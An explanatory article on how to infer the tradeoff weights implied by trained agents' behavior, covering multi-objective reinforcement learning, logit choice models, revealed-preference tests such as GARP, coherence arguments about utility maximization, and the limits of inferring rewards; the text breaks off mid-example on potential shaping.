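# Inferring the tradeoff weights implied by the behavior of trained agents

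## What is a tradeoff weight, and how can behavior reveal one?

An agent with several objectives can rarely satisfy all of them fully, so its choices show how much of one it will give up for another. A tradeoff weight is the importance of one objective relative to the others, as implied by those choices. Economists have long estimated such weights for shoppers and commuters. The same problem now arises for robots and software agents that learn from numerical rewards, and for language models. Their designers know much more about what training rewarded than about which tradeoffs the systems learned to make.

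In *TASC*, for example, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a service robot in simulation to cross a ten-by-ten-meter room where up to ten people were walking. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action (here, a speed and a turning rate) for every situation the robot can meet. The training signal is the reward, a number the robot receives after each step. The robot gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for hitting a person, hitting a wall or running out of time. It also gains half a point for each meter of progress toward the goal, and smaller terms depend on factors such as its distance from pedestrians and walls. If we ignore those smaller terms, one collision cancels 100 meters of progress.

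With ten pedestrians in the room, the finished robot ran out of time in only 0.4% of 10,000 simulated trips but collided with a pedestrian in 17.4%. Malmir and colleagues think the same incentives most plausibly explain both figures. The reward encourages forward motion and punishes a timeout as heavily as a collision, which makes waiting unattractive.

### From weights to behavior, and back

The TASC reward adds everything up into one number before training starts. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives apart, so that each step yields a list of rewards, one per objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the standard definition of a policy's value in this setting:

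V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Each r is a list of rewards, E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. V is the policy's vector return, which lists the total discounted reward the policy earns on each objective.

Take just two objectives for the service robot, avoiding pedestrian collisions and avoiding timeouts. Score each failure as −1 and ignore discounting. The vector return with ten pedestrians is then (−0.174, −0.004). Malmir and colleagues also tried overriding the trained policy with a simple rule, which stops the robot whenever the estimated time to a collision falls below a threshold. The results with ten pedestrians were these:

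| Version of the robot | Pedestrian collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping rule | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| Stops below 0.5 seconds | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Stops below 1 second | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| Stops below 2 seconds | 30.9% | 14.0% |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The robot without a rule dominates the one with the two-second rule, because the simulated pedestrians walk into a robot that has stopped. The one-second rule is also dominated. The choice between the half-second rule and no rule is a tradeoff, since each does better on one objective. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and among these four versions only the half-second rule and no rule are Pareto-optimal.

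Choosing between them requires a way to compare a collision with a timeout. Linear scalarization multiplies each entry of the vector return by a weight and adds the results. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the common choice in the field. There are other methods, and Hayes and colleagues point out that a weighted sum cannot express some preferences people have, such as a concern for fair outcomes. With equal weights on the two failures, the half-second rule wins, with 16.9 failures per hundred trips against 17.8.

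The forward problem is going from weights to a policy. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to carry two loose, stacked boxes over rough ground. They used one weight for movement and one for keeping the boxes in place, with the two summing to 1. A single policy takes the weights as an input, so an operator can change the balance after training. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the same design to trucks that trade safety against time and energy.

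Behavior does not change in proportion to the weights. Namura and colleagues tested 21 settings in simulation. Payload weights from 0.4 to 1 gave a smooth range of compromises, none of which dominated another. Below 0.4, the robot dropped its boxes so often that trips ended early, and it scored worse on both objectives, including movement.

The inverse problem is to infer the weights from behavior. More generally, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function an agent appears to optimize. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska et al., 2026) uses the recorded behavior of several experts with different goals to try to recover their shared constraints and individual preferences.

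A single observed choice gives an inequality between weights. In the table, the half-second rule reduces collisions by one percentage point and adds a tenth of a point of timeouts, so anyone who turns it down must count a timeout as more than ten times as bad as a collision. An observer who assumes that the trained robot is optimal and could have behaved either way would conclude that it weights timeouts this heavily, even though the reward penalizes the two equally. The figure of ten is unreliable, because the one-point gap is about the size of the statistical error in these rates and the comparison leaves out walls and travel time. But in general, when an agent falls short of its objective, an observer who assumes it is optimal will infer a different objective. Even perfect behavior often fits many different sets of weights.

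### Exchange rates and units

An exchange rate is the amount of one good that an agent treats as equal in value to one unit of another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes the same quantity under the name "value trade-off": the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. Under linear scalarization an agent is indifferent to a change when

w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂ = 0

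so the exchange rate is the ratio of the two weights. For the service robot it is 50 divided by 0.5, or 100 meters of progress per collision.

That figure depends on how soon the collision would happen. The robot takes sixty steps a second and has a discount factor of 0.995 per step, so a penalty ten seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value. A collision that far ahead weighs as much as five meters of progress now.

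A weight also depends on the units. Researchers usually scale weights to sum to 1, which encourages people to read them as shares of importance. Scaled that way, the weights of 50 per collision and 0.5 per meter become 0.99 for safety and 0.01 for progress. If progress is measured in kilometers instead, its unscaled weight becomes 500 per kilometer and safety's share drops to 0.09, even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed. The exchange rate stays the same, because 100 meters and 0.1 kilometers are the same distance. Readers can't tell what the agent would give up from a weight quoted without its units.

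An algorithm can also change the units a weight applies to. Namura and colleagues standardize each group of rewards by its own running statistics before applying the weights. A payload weight of 0.8 in their system therefore applies to standardized reward, and converting it to centimeters of box movement per second of delay requires those statistics.

Decision analysts, who help organizations choose between options with conflicting merits, face the same problem with people. The UK Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), warns against asking stakeholders how important each criterion is. Safety may get a very high weight because it sounds important, even if the safest and least safe options barely differ. The guide recommends swing weighting instead, in which analysts describe the worst and best levels on each criterion, then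 ask which move from worst to best matters most. Each weight is then meaningful because it refers to a specific range.

### Reading utilities from noisy choices

So far the agent has always picked the option with the higher weighted sum. Actual agents are less regular. A random utility model allows for this by giving each option's utility a fixed part and a random part. Under one convenient assumption about the random part, the result is the logit choice rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(utility/noise). For two options A and B:

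P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)/noise))

Suppose an agent picks A in 73% of trials. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the utility gap is about one unit of noise. A choice rate of 50% means no gap, 88% a gap of about two, and 95% a gap of about three. A rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9, so when choices are nearly unanimous, a few stray answers can change the estimate substantially.

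The Bradley–Terry model, used to rank chess players and sports teams, is the same rule in different notation. It gives each option a positive score, and the chance that A beats B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Setting each score to exp(utility/noise) gives the formula above. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model whose random parts are normally distributed. In Thurstone's model, a 73% choice rate means that the two utilities differ by 0.61 standard deviations of the noise in the comparison. The two models rarely rank options differently, but their utilities are in different units.

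We can get from utilities to tradeoff weights by replacing the utility with the weighted sum. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) set up the inverse problem by modeling the probability of preferring one policy to another as a logit function of the difference between their weighted vector returns.

Choice data determine only the size of each coefficient relative to the scale of the noise, as Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*. An agent with strong preferences and a lot of noise therefore looks exactly like one with weak preferences and little noise. The ratio of two coefficients can still be estimated, because the unknown scale cancels. Economists therefore estimate what travelers will pay for a faster trip by dividing the coefficient for time by the coefficient for price, as described in *Utility Models in the Preference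 & WTP Space*.

Suppose a hypothetical delivery robot chooses between pairs of routes. When two routes are equally safe, it takes the one that is 2 meters shorter 73% of the time, so a meter is worth half a noise unit. When two routes are equally long, it takes the one with a collision risk 4 percentage points lower 88% of the time, so a percentage point of risk is also worth half a noise unit. One percentage point of risk is therefore worth one meter, and if value is linear in risk, avoiding a certain collision is worth 100 meters of extra travel. If the robot were twice as noisy, the choice rates would fall to 62% and 73%, but the exchange rate would stay the same.

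### Trajectories, forced choices and self-reports

Evidence about weights comes in three forms. One is the trajectory, a step-by-step record of what an agent did. It shows the agent doing its actual job, but interpreting it requires knowing what else the agent could have done. In the TASC simulations with ten pedestrians, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot just before 78% of the collisions, and in 38% the robot was nearly at a standstill. Counting collisions without modeling the pedestrians would therefore make the robot look more reckless than it is. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) warns that weights learned from demonstrations may also distinguish the best behavior from the rest but rank the rest wrongly.

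A forced choice is a question that makes a model pick one of the listed options, usually by answering with a single letter. The experimenter controls the options and can vary one objective at a time. Researchers have used forced choices to estimate exchange rates for language models. The drawback is limited realism, since the model usually only reads a description of the outcomes and its answer has no consequences.

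Trajectories and forced choices both yield revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what an agent chooses among available options. A self-report yields a stated preference, which the agent gives when asked about its priorities. Self-reports are easy to collect, but they have known defects in people. The Government Analysis Function notes that direct ratings of how strongly people prefer one thing to another have limited repeatability, while simple rankings repeat well. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments that tested whether people give an attribute more weight, as they should, when its range of outcomes widens. The weights from direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Similarly, a language model that says it puts safety first has not said how much of anything else it would give up for how much safety,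 so its statement is compatible with almost any exchange rate.

### Why it matters whether the weights are stable

If an agent has one utility function, an observer who has estimated it can predict the agent's tradeoffs in situations it has never faced. For example, if the utility function is a weighted sum of three objectives (linear scalarization), the observer only needs to estimate two ratios between the weights. But if the tradeoffs depend on context, the observer has to measure them again in each new context, and laboratory tests predict behavior elsewhere poorly.

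An agent's exchange rate between two objectives can change even when its utility function stays the same. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of a response service for which going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. The service's managers should give up far more for the first improvement than for the second, but they have a single, nonlinear utility function throughout. It is a bigger problem when the tradeoff between two objectives depends on the level of a third, because a weighted sum is then the wrong model, even after each objective has its own curve. According to the guide, a practical sign of this is that people decline to state a preference and answer that "it depends."

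The box-carrying robot shows that the distinction can be hard to draw. Namura and colleagues added a second network that resets the weights as the robot moves. On one recorded trip over a steep slope, the tradeoff weight on the payload was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, between 0.5 and 0.7 as it walked on the flat, around 0.8 on the climb and around 0.9 on the descent. An observer who fitted one constant weight to the whole trip would have mispredicted most of it. Yet Namura and colleagues trained the second network on one fixed reward, a weighted sum of tracking the commanded speed and keeping the boxes steady, so the changing weights all served the same objective.

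## Can any behavior be explained as maximizing some utility function?

Any behavior can be explained as maximizing some utility function if the function may depend on anything. For example, a function could assign a utility of 1 to the complete history of what an agent did and 0 to every other history. The agent would then have achieved the highest possible utility, whatever it did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, popularized this construction in 2018 while disputing an argument that highly capable AI systems must pursue goals because they must behave like utility maximizers. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise treats every possible history as consistent with utility maximization.

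A utility function that fits an agent's behavior is therefore evidence about its tradeoffs only if the observer first limited which functions were allowed.

### The twitching robot

The construction also works one step at a time. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let π be its policy. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π earns 1 at every step, which is the most it could earn. This holds for any π, so the definition covers even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, with no sensors or plans. If the robot twitches at random, we can assign 1 to every twitch it might make, which makes it indifferent among them.

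This version can fail when behavior affects how long a run lasts. The service robot's trips end when it hits someone. Suppose its policy leads to a collision after 200 steps, for a total utility of 200. A robot that swerved at the last moment and then returned to the policy could exceed that total, so the policy would not be optimal. Setting utility to 0 from the first deviation onward fixes this.

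A utility function that gives 0 to everything except the agent's actual behavior predicts nothing. Suppose two twitching robots have behaved identically for an hour and are about to do different things. Each maximizes its own utility function, but nobody can tell which function belongs to which robot until they move. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) compares explaining behavior this way to explaining an event by saying that a neighbor is a witch and did it. Such a function also can't be used to estimate tradeoff weights, since it gives 0 both to a trip one meter longer than the actual one and to a trip that ends in a collision.

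Fernandez suggests asking whether a utility function helps predict a system's behavior. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as a maximizer. The twitching robot doesn't count as goal-directed, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that simulates the world and works out which twitch has the highest utility. A chess program is different, because its moves are usually easier to predict by asking which move would win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez also allows a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to people if the best model they have of it is a maximizer. Rohin Shah replied that this looser version is no basis for worrying about AI, because many people without technical training best understand their laptops as pursuing goals.

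### Limits on what utility may depend on

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may like apples more, or may have a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. An observer can't tell which explanation is right without assuming some structure for the utility function.

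If utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, some behavior doesn't maximize any utility function. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Starting with an apple, this person pays a cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to get a pear, and a third to get the apple back. The person ends up with the same apple and three cents less, which is a worse state for anyone who values money.

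But assuming that utility depends only on the current state also excludes reasonable goals. Whether an agent has kept a promise depends on what it promised earlier, and as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a reward based on the current state can express this only if the state includes the relevant past. We could add records of the past to the state, but a state that records everything is a history, and we can always construct a utility function over histories that fits the agent's behavior. We also have to assume that the agent isn't indifferent to everything, because a utility function that gives every state the same value fits any behavior.

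For inferring tradeoff weights, it is more useful to let utility depend only on named objectives, such as the entries of a vector return. Suppose the hypothetical delivery robot refuses a 10-meter detour that would cut its collision risk from 20% to 10%, but accepts a 30-meter detour that achieves the same cut. If the robot is maximizing utility, it must value the 30-meter detour at least as much as no detour, and no detour at least as much as the 10-meter detour. It must then value the 30-meter detour at least as much as the 10-meter one, even though both carry the same risk. So its choices cannot be explained by any utility function that depends only on distance and risk and always favors the shorter of two equally risky routes.

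Linear scalarization is stricter and predicts more. If the robot treats one percentage point of risk as worth one meter, that single number determines its choice between any two routes. But the list of objectives may be incomplete. If the 10-meter detour goes up a steep ramp, the robot may also be consistently trading off battery charge.

Another reply to Rohin Shah's construction is to look at the agent's full counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would do in every situation, including ones that never occur. This helps a great deal once the outcomes are fixed, but it achieves nothing alone, since the formula for U(h, a) already uses the whole policy. An agent rarely faces the same options twice in a single run, but experimenters can reset a trained agent to the same saved state and offer it A or B, then B or C, then A or C. If it picks A, B and C respectively, no ranking of the three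 fits its choices.

With enough counterfactual choices, utility can be measured. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose preferences over all gambles satisfy four axioms maximizes the expected value of a utility function. That function is unique apart from its unit and zero point, so its exchange rates are fully determined. But no experimenter can collect choices over all gambles, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that some of the axioms have no content for a finite set of options.

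An observer who can attribute any beliefs to an agent can explain almost any action with almost any goal, so the beliefs need limits too. When the service robot stops in front of a walking person, for example, it might place little weight on avoiding a collision, or it might expect the person to go around. Most methods for inferring weights avoid this problem by assuming that the agent knows the consequences of its actions, or at least their probabilities.

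### Redescribing the outcomes

All these limits depend on a fixed description of the outcomes, and a more detailed description can remove them. For example, the person who paid three cents to end up with the same apple maximizes a utility function that depends on when they hold each fruit. The function assigns 1 to holding a quince after the first swap, 1 to a pear after the second, 1 to an apple after the third, and 0 to every other holding. Each cent is worth 0.01. The three swaps then give a total utility of 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout gives only 1.

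The agent that picked A over B, B over C and C over A can be explained as maximizing a utility function in the same way. We can split A into two outcomes, "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative," and do the same for B and C. Each of the resulting six outcomes appears in only one choice, so no choice can contradict another.

Redescribing outcomes to fit an agent's choices is sometimes legitimate. Suppose the delivery robot will travel one extra meter to avoid a percentage point of risk by day, and three extra meters by night. We could say that its exchange rate changes with context, or that it has one stable utility function in which darkness matters, perhaps because its cameras work poorly at night. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so whether an agent has one stable utility function depends on which outcomes we count as the same. A sensible rule is to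 decide which features distinguish outcomes before looking at the choices, and to add another, such as darkness, only if it improves predictions of new choices.

### Budget choices that no utility function fits

Economists have a setting in which just two choices can refute utility maximization. An agent divides a budget between goods, and the observer changes the prices and the budget. Andrews, who proposes using such tests to evaluate and train AI systems, gives the standard definitions. In observation t the agent faces prices p_t and buys the bundle x_t, and p_t · x_s is what another bundle x_s would have cost at those prices. Economists call x_t directly revealed preferred to x_s if the agent could have afforded x_s when it bought x_t:

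p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t

Bundles can also be linked by a chain of such comparisons, in which case x_t is simply "revealed preferred" to x_s. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) then forbids one thing: the agent must never buy x_s at prices where x_t would have cost strictly less. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, connects this to utility. A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that further units add less and less.)

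Here is a violation with two goods and a budget of 10:

| Prices | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

The agent buys four units of whichever good is more expensive and two of the other. When the first good costs 2 and the second costs 1, it spends its budget of 10 on (4, 2). It could have bought (2, 4) and had 2 left over, enough to get (2.5, 5). If the agent is maximizing utility, (4, 2) must be at least as good as (2.5, 5), which is better than (2, 4) if more is better. When the second good is more expensive, the agent buys (2, 4), and the same reasoning makes (2, 4) better than (4, 2). No increasing utility function can explain both choices.

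The theorem also gives a calculation that works for larger sets of choices. GARP holds exactly when we can find a utility number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each observation, such that for every pair

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t)

The number λ_t is the value of one more unit of budget. In the example, the two inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

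Rohin Shah's construction fails here because utility can depend only on the bundle and more must be better. The second condition can be weakened. As Andrews explains, every bundle only needs to have a slightly better one nearby, and if any such utility function fits the choices, a continuous, increasing and concave one does too. The first condition is essential because if the agent values expensive goods for being expensive, as some wine buyers do, the same bundle at two prices is two different outcomes, and the contradiction disappears.

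The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) can show that an agent has no stable utility function over the listed goods. When the agent's choices satisfy GARP, many utility functions usually fit them, so a range of exchange rates between the goods remains possible.

### How bad is a violation, and how hard was the test?

Real agents make small mistakes, and a single mistake can violate GARP. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. It counts x_t as directly revealed preferred to x_s only if x_s would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent on x_t. The index is the supremum of the values of e at which no violations remain. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10. The violation remains for any e above 0.8 and disappears at 0.8, so the index is 0.8. People often interpret this as the agent wasting up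 to 20% of its budget.

The index can miss a violation. Suppose the agent buys (3, 4) in the second observation, with a budget of 11. That bundle would have cost exactly 10 at the first prices, so the agent had just enough to buy it when it chose (4, 2). At the second prices, (4, 2) costs only 8. These choices violate GARP, but for any e below 1 the first comparison no longer counts, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range rules out such ties with probability one, provided the agent spends its whole budget and decides each case separately.

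Money-pump indices avoid this problem by measuring how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the original example, a trader could buy each bundle for 8 at the prices where it is cheap and sell it to the agent for 10 at the other prices. The trader would gain 4 on sales of 20. But according to Andrews, these indices can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly.

A high score means little if the test is hard to fail. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power as the probability that an agent choosing at random violates GARP. For the two budgets in the table, suppose the random agent is equally likely to pick any point on its budget line. It violates GARP only if it buys more than 3⅓ units of the expensive good both times. The probability of doing so is one third for each budget, so the test's power is one ninth, or 11%, and a random agent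 passes 89% of the time.

A random chooser is more likely to violate GARP when it makes more choices. With ten choices at each of the two price pairs, it does so about 97% of the time. But adding budgets doesn't make a violation more likely if their lines never cross. If prices stay the same and only the budget grows, the agent can never afford a later bundle when it buys an earlier one, so its choices satisfy GARP whatever they are.

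Simple rankings have the same problem. With three options there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, only two of which are cycles, so an agent that flips a coin for each pair looks consistent 75% of the time. With five options the figure is about 12%, and with ten it is about one in ten million. If we relabel each outcome by its alternative, as above, the figure rises to 100% for any number of options. Researchers have run GARP tests on language models, and a near-perfect score on these should also be compared with how random choices would score.

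Passing even a demanding test shows only that the agent acts as if it had a utility function. For example, a three-line program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods never violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), because it buys the same amounts as an agent that maximizes the product of the two quantities.

### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent tries to get what it prefers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about an agent whose rationality is unknown. They divide the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π = p(R). The observer sees the policy but can't recover R and p from it, even knowing what the agent would do in situations it never encounters.

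Many pairs of planner and reward function give the same policy π. The planner might perfectly maximize a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, as in Rohin Shah's construction. It might perfectly minimize the negative of that reward. Or it might ignore the reward and always produce π, in which case every reward function fits.

We can see what this does to a tradeoff weight by going back to the service robot. Its half-second stopping rule prevented ten collisions for every timeout it added. Suppose the robot could choose whether to use the rule, and declined it:

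| Assumption about the robot | What declining the rule implies |
|---|---|
| It picks the better option | A timeout is more than 10 times as bad as a collision |
| It picks the worse option | A timeout is less than 10 times as bad as a collision |
| It picks the better option but thinks the rule prevents a tenth as many collisions | A timeout is worse than a collision |
| It ignores the consequences | Nothing |

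The perverse robot is a smaller problem for exchange rates than a robot that is mistaken about one objective. Reversing every preference doesn't change which options an agent is indifferent between. An agent that dislikes both distance and risk therefore has the same exchange rate between the two as an agent that likes both but always picks the option it likes least. In the third row, by contrast, underestimating the prevented collisions by a factor of ten changes the implied exchange rate by a factor of ten. Behavior alone can't distinguish a robot that underestimates collisions from one that gives them little weight.

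The random utility model already assumes that an agent is more likely to choose the better option. If it assumed the opposite, we would conclude that B is better when an agent usually picks A over B.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest planner and reward that fit an agent's behavior doesn't reliably pick out the true ones. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a few lines to a program for the true pair is enough to run the planner on the reward and obtain the agent's policy. A few more lines define a false pair, made up of a perfect planner and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. The false pair is therefore more complex than the true one by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the agent is.

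A false explanation of an agent's behavior may well be shorter than the true one, because the true one has to describe the agent's goals and its mistakes separately. In a short talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behavior tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational," under which every decision anyone has ever made was optimal. Collecting more data doesn't help, since the competing explanations all predict exactly the same behavior.

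An observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf can make a large mistake. Suppose a reward function R and its opposite, −R, both fit the agent's behavior, and R can range from a worst value m to a best value M. An action that achieves v under R falls short of the best by M − v if R is correct, and by v − m if −R is correct. These shortfalls add up to M − m, so whatever the observer does, one of them is at least half the full range.

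Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't supply the normative assumptions an observer needs, such as which behavior counts as a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the right assumption may be resource rationality, the idea that apparent irrationality often comes from making good use of limited time and computing power. People who plan only a few steps ahead, for example, may be saving effort. An observer can give higher prior probability to planners that need less computation, and this may be enough to identify preferences where favoring simpler explanations was not. Resource rationality is still an assumption about rationality, though. Minimizing the opposite of a reward takes as much computation as maximizing the reward, so favoring planners that need less computation can't rule out the perverse planner. The observer must also assume that the agent thinks in order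 to get what it wants.

Other researchers have proposed learning people's biases from data along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this works without some constraint on what the biases can be, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

One could also object that the simplicity argument applies to physics too, yet physics has made progress. Physicists explain what they observe by combining laws with initial conditions, and a contrived pair of laws and conditions could reproduce the same observations with little extra complexity. Physicists have made progress partly because they can see the same laws at work under many different initial conditions, while someone observing a person sees one planner with one set of goals.

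Trained agents are closer to the physics case. Engineers can train the same kind of network with the same algorithm on many different rewards and see how the policy changes. The box-carrying robot takes its weights as an input and moves differently when an operator changes them, which rules out a planner that ignores them. Engineers can also measure which mistakes a training method tends to produce on tasks where they set the reward, and allow for those mistakes when estimating another agent's weights. They still have to assume that each agent learned to pursue the reward it was trained on, and that the other agent makes the same kinds of mistakes as the agents they measured.

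## When does optimal behavior determine the weights?

Optimal behavior usually leaves a range of weights possible, because many different weights make the same policy best. This is true even if we know the agent's objectives and the vector return of every policy available to it, and the agent always follows the policy with the highest weighted sum of returns.

### The weights behind one choice

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, with vector returns (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10). If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the policies are worth 10w, 7 and 10(1 − w). The agent picks the middle policy if 7 is at least as large as the other two values, which holds for any w from 0.3 to 0.7. If we see it pick that policy, one unit of the first objective could therefore be worth anything from about 0.43 to 2.3 units of the second.

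In a second environment, the middle policy returns only (6, 6). If the same agent switches to (10, 0) there, then 10w must be at least 6. Together, the two choices put w between 0.6 and 0.7. The table shows what each possible choice would imply, including in a third environment discussed below.

| Middle return | Agent picks (10, 0) | Agent picks the middle | Agent picks (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
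| (7, 7) | w at least 0.7 | w from 0.3 to 0.7 | w at most 0.3 |
| (6, 6) | w at least 0.6 | w from 0.4 to 0.6 | w at most 0.4 |
| (4, 4) | w at least 0.5 | no w | w at most 0.5 |

With more objectives, the range becomes a region. The weights that make a policy with return V best are those for which

w · V ≥ w · V′ for every achievable return V′

Mathematicians call this set the normal cone at V. It is a cone because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number keeps them in the set. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) uses normal cones to find the weights that make a controller act as if it followed a strict order of priorities. In our first environment, an agent that cares about the second objective only to break ties picks (10, 0), and so does an agent with w = 0.8. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell an absolute priority from a large but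 finite weight.

How precisely a choice determines the weights depends on the alternatives. The return (7, 7) is a corner of the set of available returns, so many weights lead to it. If the available returns instead form a smooth curve, each point is optimal for only one set of weights. For example, if the agent can reach any point on a quarter circle of radius 10 and picks (8, 6), its weights must be in the ratio 8 to 6, so w is 0.57. More observations help only if the weights still under consideration would lead to different choices. Once we know that w is between 0.6 and 0.7, offering a middle return of (9, 9) doesn't narrow the range, because every remaining w leads to the same choice. A middle return of (6.5, 6.5) would halve the range, and four tests that each halve it would narrow it to less than 0.01.

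### Policies that no weights select

In the third environment, the middle policy returns (4, 4). It is Pareto-optimal because each of the others is worse on one objective, but no linear weights select it. It scores 4 under any weights w and 1 − w, while the better of the two extreme policies scores the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w), which is at least 5. Such policies are called unsupported.

An agent could still have good reason to choose (4, 4). For example, an agent that maximizes the smaller of its two returns picks the middle policy in all three environments. An observer who saw only the first two choices would conclude that w is between 0.4 and 0.6 and confidently predict that the agent will never pick (4, 4).

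This problem disappears if the agent can randomize and cares only about averages. It can flip a coin between the two extremes and average (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). With such mixtures, every Pareto-optimal average return maximizes some weighted sum. But an agent that wants each run to be balanced would reject the coin flip, because every run would end with 0 on one objective. Nonlinear goals like this one are also harder to optimize. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that the agent's utility may no longer be a sum of rewards for each step, and that its best policy may have to randomize or change over time. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) says that linear weights remain ubiquitous in the field despite their limitations because they are simple to use and easy to interpret.

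What an estimator that assumes linear weights does with an agent that picks (4, 4) depends on how it is built:

- If it solves the inequalities and requires the weights to sum to 1, it finds no solution.
- If it doesn't fix the sum, it finds that weights of zero fit, because an agent that cares about nothing is happy with any policy.
- If it also allows negative weights, it finds that −1 and −1 fit, since −8 is better than −10. It then reports that the agent dislikes both of the things it wants.
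- If it assumes logit noise of a fixed size, it always returns an answer. With a noise of 1, the best fit is w = 0.5, and the fitted model expects the agent to pick (4, 4) only 16% of the time.

The last case is the most dangerous, because a weight of 0.5 looks sensible. An observer would notice the problem only by checking how well the fitted model predicts the choices.

The same failures can occur when every choice is optimal but the weights vary. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example in which people minimize two quantities but differ in which one they care about more. The standard method treats the differences between their decisions as noise around a single optimum. The average decision lies in the interior of the feasible region, where it is optimal only if both weights are zero. If the method must pick a point on the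 boundary, it infers weights of −1 and −1, as if people were trying to increase both quantities.

A single agent whose weights change with context would cause the same problem. If it picks (10, 0) in half its runs and (0, 10) in the rest, its average return is (5, 5). When (7, 7) is available, no positive weights make that average optimal, even though each choice may have been optimal for the agent's weights at the time. Shah and colleagues avoid pooling different people this way by giving each expert separate weights over the same features.

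### When the rewards are unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the objectives and how much of each the agent gets. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer often knows only the situations and actions and has to infer what earns a reward, so many more explanations fit the agent's behavior.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the units. Adding the same amount to every step gives the agent a background income that it gets whatever it does. (This holds only if the agent can't affect how long a run lasts. If the service robot earned a point per step, it would have a reason to dawdle.)

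Potential shaping is more serious for tradeoff weights. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up the discounted rewards over a run, every Φ term except the starting state's appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting state's term remains. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

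Consider a simplified delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9. When it is empty, it can pick up a parcel or wait. When it has a parcel, it can deliver it or hold on to it. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Event | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a parcel | 0 | 4.5 |
| Holding it for one step | 0 | −0.5 |
| Delivering it | 10 | 5 |

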